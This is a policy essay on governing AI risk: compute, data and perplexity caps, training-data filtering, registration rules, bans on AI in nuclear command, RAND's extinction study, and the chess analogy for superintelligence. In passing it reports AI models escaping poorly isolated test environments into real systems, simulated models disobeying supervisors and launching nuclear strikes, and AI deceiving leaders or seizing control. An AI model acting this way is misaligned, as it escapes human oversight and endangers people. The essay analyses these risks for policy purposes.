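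The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early example with its V3 model, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the compute at which European law imposes extra duties. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests.

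A cap on data has a different weakness, because someone has to define what counts. If it counts only distinct text, a developer can train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes work almost as well as new text. If it counts only text that people wrote, developers can use *synthetic data*, which other models generate. A rule that counts every token processed covers both cases, but some tokens are more useful than others. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft trained a small model on about seven billion tokens of selected web text and synthetic textbooks. It solved 51% of the problems in a standard Python test, while StarCoder, a model twelve times its size trained on a trillion tokens, solved 34%. The result covers only one narrow skill, but a government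 worried about a narrow skill, such as writing malicious software, could not rely much on a cap on tokens.

### Limits based on perplexity

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by capping the result of training instead of its inputs. One measure of that result is *perplexity*, the number e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. An algorithm that improves the model's predictions lowers the perplexity, so the developer reaches the limit sooner.

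OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits of this kind on November 22, 2026. Developers would agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a set standard. He also published OpenAI's scores. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he concedes that the scores help competitors but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

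Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the essay does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty.

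In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) dismissed the essay as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His complaint is reasonable because the essay doesn't name an outsider to whom developers would have to prove anything. But it is unfair to the underlying idea, since a limit that moves only when a developer gives an outsider such proof could be quite strict. The monitoring condition also shows which danger OpenAI had in mind. Monitoring can expose a model that works against its developers, and some misuse by customers, but it doesn't help once a thief has copied the model.

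Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it covers only pretraining and leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so it would reach a limit first, even though it scores 137 and o3 scores 149.

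OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz notes that its pretraining scores barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of that period's progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrain OpenAI more today than it would have in 2024.

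Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how fast AI would keep progressing under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading companies, but if it holds for them, a gain that now takes 12 months would take about 23 under the limit. It could take less time, since companies barred from improving pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. They could also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which doesn't change its perplexity.

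Kaplan also objects that companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to text that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch such a crude change but might struggle to catch subtler changes to the training objective or the data. Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the cap could increase the risk of loss of control, so it would not be a general measure in the decision rule's sense.

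Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI speeds up AI research. He chose these measures to help prevent *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, from happening without human oversight. They are more directly related to that danger than perplexity is, but they may not be easier to use. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

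Larsen and colleagues would accept a perplexity limit anyway, provided a reasonable third party ran it. Their largest worry is *overhang*, in which researchers keep discovering better algorithms that their companies cannot use, and AI capabilities jump if the limit ends or someone steals the discoveries. They argue that a delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and they would prefer to limit algorithmic research as well.

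*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) makes the more philosophical objection that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. A cap doesn't need that assumption, only a score that rises and falls with the danger. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is stronger evidence against that link than Brock's argument is. Governments could check whether a limit had slowed the growth of capability scores. To know whether the slower growth had made anyone safer, they would also need to know which abilities matter and what people had done with the added time.

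### Removing chosen content

Developers can also restrict what a model learns from, rather than how much. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this in October 2026 before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Its staff had noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as they scaled up the later stages of training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the staff traced this ability to security-related material in the general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, although nobody had meant to train the model to hack.

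Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept ordinary coding tasks. It then compared the filtered model with one trained on the unfiltered data, using an in-house test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. The unfiltered model solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the filtered model, which Moonshot released, solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

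This measure needed a threat model from the start. Moonshot had to decide that the harm was cyberattack, that the people to worry about were those who would download the model, that security material would give them their advantage, and how much ability was too much. It argued that K3.1 Pro does not extend what attackers can do because it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That reasoning is weaker for attackers whom the closed models' safeguards would have stopped. Filtering out hacking material also does nothing about a model's knowledge of pathogens.

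The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two problems with filtering training data. Much dangerous knowledge also has good uses, so removing it makes a model worse at tasks such as defending computers or developing vaccines. A model can also combine harmless pieces of information into a dangerous ability. Users may then restore what the developer removed, with varying ease, by supplying it in a prompt or training the model further. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats from the pretraining data of small models. The models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt.

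Moonshot's comparison is at least a direct test of whether filtering works, and caps on training have no such test. Only Moonshot can measure the effect of the filtering, because outsiders can test the released model but do not have the unfiltered version.

### Registration rules in December 2026

Governments that want to know about large models have mostly used compute as the trigger.

| Rule | Threshold | What it asks of developers | Status |
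|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for biological sequence models) | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
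| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to California, with 72 hours for incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US framework of June 2026 | The most advanced models | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | Voluntary |

The European rule comes closest to registration of training runs. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing well ahead, the notice can fall due before training ends. The total includes compute used to generate synthetic data and to train the model further after the main run, which narrows two of the gaps in a simple cap. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses none.

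California also counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its law does not require developers to give notice of a training run. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. New York will require large developers to file a statement with a new state office, which amounts to a register of companies rather than training runs.

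The federal framework is harder to classify because the executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement, yet on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

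An error in the threshold matters less for registration than for a cap. If the threshold is too low, registration makes a company file an unnecessary notice, whereas a cap stops it from training the model. Heim and Koessler make a related argument in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommending compute as a first filter because a developer can calculate it before training. Regulators would then examine models more closely to decide which need safeguards. A compute filter still misses some models, such as DeepSeek's V3, whose training run fell below every general threshold in the table.

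### Whether registration can come before a threat model

Supporters of registration can argue that it has to come before a complete threat model, because without required disclosure a government might never get the facts to build one. To judge whether AI might soon improve itself without human help, an outsider must know how much research AI already does and who checks it, and only the companies have that information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see inside AI companies, and proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute.

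Public health offers a precedent. England began civil registration of deaths in 1837, when doctors still disagreed about how cholera spread. In 1854 the registered addresses of the dead gave the physician John Snow some of his best evidence for his theory that contaminated water carried the disease, although the register had not been designed with that theory in mind.

The same episode supports the objection that a regulator must know what to ask for, since nobody would have counted deaths by water supplier without suspecting the water. The registers did not record who supplied a household's water, so Snow went door to door in south London to find out. The General Register Office then told local registrars to record the supplier for each cholera death. In the first seven weeks of the epidemic, there were 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied from a polluted stretch of the Thames, and 37 per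 10,000 houses supplied from further upstream.

The usefulness of AI companies' disclosures also depends on the threat model. Anthropic's measure of how much research AI performs matters to someone who fears that AI will improve itself, but someone who fears misuse would rather know who can obtain the model and how the company screens its customers. Even a registration form with only a name, a date and the amount of compute would be based on the assumption that danger grows with scale.

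Access to the facts does not settle what they mean, either. METR received a high degree of access when it examined how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained uncertain about them. A registry could compel a company to hand over such material in confidence, but its staff would still need competing accounts of where AI research is heading in order to decide which further facts would distinguish between them.

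The objection therefore holds against a register whose questions never change, but not against registration as a first step. A regulator can begin with a few facts about large runs and add questions as its threat models improve, if the law allows follow-up. The EU AI Act does, since the Commission may demand further documents and evaluate models itself. In the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models entered real computer systems during tests. A list of training runs would have included those models but would not have shown that the test environments were poorly isolated. An official who had already considered how a model might escape from a test could have asked about the isolation beforehand.

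## Keeping AI out of nuclear command systems

A rule that keeps AI out of nuclear command restricts one use of AI without limiting which models developers can train. Its supporters must say what they want to protect and what they want to prevent, but they don't have to explain why an AI system would cause a launch. Whether the rule would work depends on exactly what it forbids, because people use phrases such as "keeping AI out" and "human control" for measures that block different things.

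### What a nuclear command system does

A nuclear command system warns leaders of an attack, lets them decide how to respond, and carries their orders to the crews who operate the weapons. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of missile launches and radars track the incoming missiles. Officers assess the data and brief the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the president may have only minutes to decide. The order includes codes that crews use to confirm it is genuine.

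AI could be used at each stage. During warning, a model could separate real launches from sensor noise. During the decision, it could summarize intelligence, predict an adversary's response, recommend targets or, at the extreme, choose whether to launch. During transmission, it could route messages around damaged links, look for intruders or check that an order is authentic.

The boundary of the nuclear command system is hard to define. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that even the fullest descriptions leave out many networks and sensors. A ban on AI in "nuclear command" would have to specify whether it covers, for example, a general-purpose satellite whose images end up in the president's briefing.

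### Three measures that people confuse

An *air gap* means that a protected system has no network connection to any other. It makes remote intrusion much harder, but it doesn't exclude AI, because the military can install a model inside the isolated system. A *launch ban* reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for people but still allows AI to advise them. An *advice ban* keeps AI out of attack warning and out of the advice leaders receive.

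The table shows what each measure does on its own, assuming that everyone complies with it.

| Route to a wrongful launch | Air gap | Launch ban | Advice ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or an AI system breaks in over a network | Much harder | No effect, unless a launch also needs physical action by people | No effect |
| The military's own AI orders a launch | No effect | Prevents it | No effect |
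| The military's own AI misreads sensor data | No effect | No effect | Prevents it |
| Someone deceives the sensors | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Messages from outside mislead a leader or persuade staff | No effect | No effect | Little effect |

Even the protection in the first row fails if something can cross the gap. The Stuxnet malware reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, probably on a removable drive. Operators can also wrongly believe a system is isolated, as they did in the 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems.

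### Whether the measure needs a forecast

A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons already contains a coarse threat model. The asset is the arsenal, the harm is a launch that no authorized person chose, and the step to block is software giving the order. The ban blocks that step whether the software malfunctions, an insider misuses it, or it pursues a goal of its own. The ban is targeted, in that it does nothing about other AI catastrophes such as those involving pathogens, but it is close to a general measure against the military's own software starting a nuclear war.

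The military would also give up very little under the ban, since people already make this decision. Suppose a nuclear war would kill a billion people and the ban lowers its probability by one in a million per year. The expected benefit is 1,000 lives a year. Someone could support the ban even if they thought the real reduction was a hundred times smaller, and without forecasting which failure would come first.

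*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, should have to meet the established risk thresholds that already apply to defence systems. A model would stay out until whoever wants to install it had shown that it was reliable enough. This argument doesn't rely on a forecast of catastrophe. It would support an advice ban as well as a launch ban, but only for models that fail the test. Engineers would still have to design a test for a warning system, even though nobody has data from a real nuclear attack.

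A launch ban is arguably easy for governments to accept because it achieves little. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely ever to hand the launch decision to a machine. It attributes the danger to arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines, all of which could make people more likely to start a war. If that is right, a launch ban is still worth having as insurance, but a ban alone would leave most of the risk in place.

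### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, is the most detailed public attempt to trace how AI could lead to nuclear use. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues doubted that estimates of the probability of extinction were much use to policymakers. They instead tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI "is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity".

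They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and the deliberate heating of the climate. For each, they asked whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, without asking whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction. They concluded that an AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems
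- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without human maintenance

The study, as quoted by ABC News, found that safeguards "built into the command and control systems" prevent AI from causing nuclear use "at present". It also found, Vermeer writes, that even if those safeguards failed and an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. People are too dispersed, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

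The hypothesis was less well supported in other cases. The team could not rule out extinction by pathogens, and it regarded deliberate heating of the climate as a true extinction threat, though it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team on three routes to nuclear use. A government could deliberately put AI models into the decision chain. AI could deceive the people who decide, either with "soft" disinformation about an adversary's intentions or with "hard" deception such as manipulated technical data. Or AI could gain unauthorized control at a future time when safeguards are weak. A government can ask what would make each route possible and watch for that change, which it could not do with only a probability of extinction.

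The researchers found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", but that does not show that no way exists, particularly if the AI would be better at finding one than they are. A launch that killed three billion people would also not count as extinction, though most governments would do almost anything to prevent it, so the finding about survivors gives no reason to relax the safeguards. The safeguards protect least against soft disinformation. If false messages convince a president that an attack is necessary, even a system that works perfectly will deliver the order, because the order is genuine.

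### False data and persuasion

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles because its sensors had picked up sunlight glinting off the tops of clouds (World Economic Forum, 2018). Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be false and told his superiors so. This is the best-known nuclear false alarm, and it involved neither AI nor an intruder. An air gap would not have prevented it, because the false data came in through the system's own sensors. If Petrov had passed the warning on and Soviet leaders had launched, they would not have violated a ban on launches by AI, because people would have made the decision.

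A government that wants to guard against this pathway needs a more detailed threat model. To protect against a faulty or deceived sensor, it can require confirmation from a sensor based on a different physical principle, as the United States does by checking infrared satellites against radar. To protect against a forged message, it needs an independent channel for checking with the supposed sender. It can guard against persuasion of staff with measures such as vetting and a rule that no one can carry out a critical step alone. An official who knew only that AI might somehow cause a launch would have no reason to choose one of these defences over another.

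The Future of Life Institute (2023) warns that meaningful human control is difficult to ensure because people tend to trust machines too much, as has already been shown in other fields. An officer who has watched an AI tool give correct answers for ten years may not distrust it the way Petrov distrusted his system.

A model can also give bad advice. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a study that put five language models, including GPT-4, in charge of simulated nations. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In a later study of twelve newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Companies have since replaced these models, and simulated leaders have nothing at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would behave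 in a real command post. They are still a reason to test any model that advises on escalation, even if a person makes the final decision.

AI could contribute to nuclear war without being part of the command system. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) assesses AI's effect on second-strike credibility, a state's ability to retaliate after an attack. If AI helped one country find another's missile submarines, the second country might feel pressure to launch early in a crisis. None of the three measures would address that pressure.

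### The military case for AI

Military planners have serious reasons to want AI in parts of the system. In a 2024 law, Congress said that AI could make strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure, make planning more efficient and improve the modelling of how weapons function. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, adds predictive maintenance, or replacing parts before they fail. Better warning could also prevent a war, because a leader who learns within a minute that an alarm is false has no reason to launch.

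Whether AI in a warning system lowers the risk depends on how many false alarms it removes and how many of the rest officers catch. Suppose a system produces ten false alarms in a century and officers catch nine, so one reaches the country's leader. An AI filter then cuts the false alarms to four. If the officers stay as sceptical as before, an average of 0.4 false alarms per century reach the leader. If they come to trust the filter and catch only half, two reach the leader, twice as many as before the filter was added. With officers who catch half, the filter would have to cut the false alarms to two to keep the risk unchanged.

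The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an advice ban is harder to justify than a launch ban. An advice ban could give up a safety benefit, so a government has to estimate error rates and human reactions before it knows whether the ban would help. Maintenance tools raise few of these problems, so there is little reason to exclude them.

### What governments have promised

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). According to Dawn, an official Chinese summary echoed the point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it the first such statement by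 the two countries. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not warning or advice, and it doesn't define human control or provide for inspection.

Other commitments cover earlier steps in the process. According to an article reposted by techyes, American policy in 2022 kept a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Britain and France promise "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends both commitments to warning and advice. But they require only that people take part, so a person reading out an AI system's assessment would satisfy them.

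The 2024 law made it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The provision states a policy but contains no explicit ban. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text.

Congress considered firmer language in 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, according to her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban into its draft of the annual defence bill, covering any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft does not ban AI from nuclear targeting. The House committee's version was less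 specific and deferred more to the Pentagon, which President Trump had told to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. Cooper and Burke (2026) show in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's. The bill was not yet law in early December.

A separate U.S. Senate bill, Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would also forbid using AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". But another section allows AI to support analysis and recommendations. If a model ranks a hundred targets and an officer approves the top ten, lawyers could argue about whether the model or the officer selected them.

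On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025). It demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution accepts that states may put AI into these systems, and like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, it does not bind them.

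The United Nations reported a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine. According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), all nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained. So China abstained and the United States voted no, even though the text notes their joint statement from the year before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote with a wider opposition to international controls on AI. The United States had objected to a companion resolution, saying it could lead to "a global governance regime".

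### Checking that a state keeps its promise

Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can measure. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. According to Help Net Security, inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. Inspectors have no comparable way to tell from an AI model's parameters how it will behave in a crisis.

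A promise to keep AI out of nuclear command is even harder to verify. Inspectors would have to examine a state's most secret systems, and a rival who learned how launch orders travel could plan to block them. Even a thorough inspection would be out of date as soon as someone updated the software. Help Net Security describes a proposal to monitor how much compute each country uses for military AI. Monitoring might reveal a large training programme, but a trained model that classifies radar signals can run on modest hardware, and the amount of compute it uses doesn't show whether it is part of a nuclear command system.

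How much this matters depends on a state's reasons to cheat. Leaders have a strong interest in keeping the launch decision for themselves, so a launch ban may hold without inspectors. The main reason to break it is fear that an enemy's first strike will kill the leadership before it can respond. That fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to act. States have a much more ordinary reason to break an advice ban, because one that secretly uses AI in its warning systems may get faster and more accurate warnings than one that doesn't.

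A country can still adopt either ban on its own. If its software might launch nuclear weapons by mistake, removing that software makes the country safer even if its rivals keep theirs, because a mistaken launch would invite retaliation against its own cities.

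## Predicting the outcome without knowing the route

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that people can know this without being able to name the steps. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, by contrast, blocks a known step. Yudkowsky and Soares call a prediction an "easy call" when almost every path leads to the same end, and a "hard call" when the answer depends on which path events take.

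Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their examples. Nobody knows which numbers a lottery player will pick or which will come up, but the ticket will almost certainly lose. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube in hot water will be in ten minutes, but the ice will melt. The book adds that an amateur can predict that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, will win without being able to predict its moves.

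As probability theory, this is sound. The chance of an outcome is a sum over the possible paths:

P(outcome) = P(path 1) × P(outcome | path 1) + P(path 2) × P(outcome | path 2) + …

P(outcome | path 1) is the chance of the outcome if events take path 1. If that chance is close to 1 on every path, the outcome is nearly certain, however likely each path is.

For the lottery and the ice, anyone can check that the probability of the predicted outcome is close to 1. A ticket with six numbers out of 49 has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning the jackpot. Melting 20 grams of ice takes about 6,700 joules, which 200 grams of water at 80°C releases by cooling eight degrees. The same arithmetic shows when the prediction would fail. If someone poured that water over a kilogram of ice, about four fifths of the ice would stay frozen until the room warmed it. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence,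 so that prediction relies much more on the comparison with chess.

### The premises of the chess comparison

The comparison needs four premises:

1. The opponent is much stronger than we are.
2. Its aim conflicts with ours.
3. The contest is one that strength decides.
4. The weaker side has no sufficient head start.

All four are true of an amateur who plays Stockfish from the normal starting position. For superintelligence, people dispute each of them, and the doubts multiply. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 66%. The review on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, guesses that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both authors work, puts the probability of extinction at 95% to 99%. To reach even 95% by this argument alone, each premise would need a probability of almost 99%. (People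 could also die in ways that don't require all four premises, so the product isn't the total risk.)

### A much stronger opponent

Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to far surpass people because companies are trying to build such systems, AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics limits machines to human ability. They add that chips switch far faster than neurons fire and that software can copy itself in minutes.

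Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of this idea because they consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", a phrase that *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes in a reply to them. If ability has no single scale, it isn't clear what "much stronger" means.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* presents a blocked chess position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A person can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates White as clearly winning because it doesn't search far enough ahead. Stockfish's chess rating is still more than 800 points above the human record. An AI system could likewise have blind spots that a child would notice and still defeat humanity, provided it was better at whatever decides the contest. This argument saves the premise only if we can say what would decide the contest.

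### Conflicting aims and the meaning of winning

The rules of chess guarantee a conflict between the players, but the book has to argue that one would arise with AI. It argues that engineers don't write a model's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well, and the resulting drives may match the engineers' intentions only under training conditions. Similarly, evolution selected people for having children, but people invented contraception.

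Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, test the results and make changes. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would decide to.

A critic in one forum discussion thinks the Stockfish comparison looks weaker once you fill in the details. The critic asks why the contest would be zero-sum, and why all humans would be on one side and all AI systems on the other. "Winning" could also mean either that AI gets more resources than people have or that it kills everyone. Predicting that AI would win is therefore not the same as predicting extinction, since a country can be much poorer than its neighbour without its citizens dying.

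The book gives a reason to expect deaths and not just defeat. In its story, an AI system that no longer needs people either kills them directly or expands its industry until they die as a side effect, for example because waste heat has boiled the oceans. This is a claim about how the harm happens, so the argument now includes part of a pathway.

### Contests that strength does not decide

Intelligence doesn't help in a lottery, where a genius's ticket is as likely to lose as anyone else's. Whether it would decide a struggle for control of the world depends on how much it helps in predicting and steering events.

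Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that chess is a poor guide. Both players see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Generals act on partial information, and even the cleverest scientists are regularly wrong about how an experiment will turn out, so scientific progress depends on the time and equipment needed to run experiments.

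The review also uses one of the book's arguments against it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody can predict the specific results of evolution "no matter how clever you are", and they think the same difficulty will cause attempts to align AI to fail. Yet they guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new life forms. If some systems are too complex for any mind to predict, living things may be among them.

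Kraus reports the authors' reply that a superintelligence would use simulations, extract more from existing data, design its technology with wide margins for error, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would be enough for a system only moderately better than people. They disagree partly about how large the gap in ability would be, which nobody has measured.

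### Chess with a head start

Chess players of unequal strength sometimes play at odds, with the stronger player starting without one of their pieces. The blogger titotal used such games in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* to test whether a large enough material advantage can make up for a lack of skill.

titotal is an amateur with an estimated rating of 1,100. In the standard rating system, a player's expected score is

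expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the number of points by which the opponent's rating is higher. The version of Stockfish in the experiment had an estimated rating of 3,549, so titotal's expected score in a normal game was about one in 1.3 million.

titotal played ten games against Stockfish with its queen removed and lost one. titotal avoided large blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual point values, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30%. Exchanging all the knights and bishops would leave 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and would also leave Stockfish fewer pieces for setting traps. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, titotal won about half the games. When it started without one rook, Stockfish won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about 30 more games to get a win.

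Readers objected that Stockfish's developers had not built it for such positions. It assumes its opponent will find good replies, so when it is far behind it plays defensively and doesn't set traps. Other programmers have since adapted a different engine, Leela, to play odds games by exploiting the mistakes people tend to make.

These versions do much better. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook against club players and masters with an average rating of 2,166. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Every human who won had an accuracy score of at least 97%. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, again without a rook, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost nine.

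In early 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, with a total score of 20 to 14. This means titotal's nine wins depended a lot on the choice of opponent.

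Even so, a large enough head start can let a weaker player win. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, and beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. More time to think also helps the weaker side. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in blitz but only 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem.

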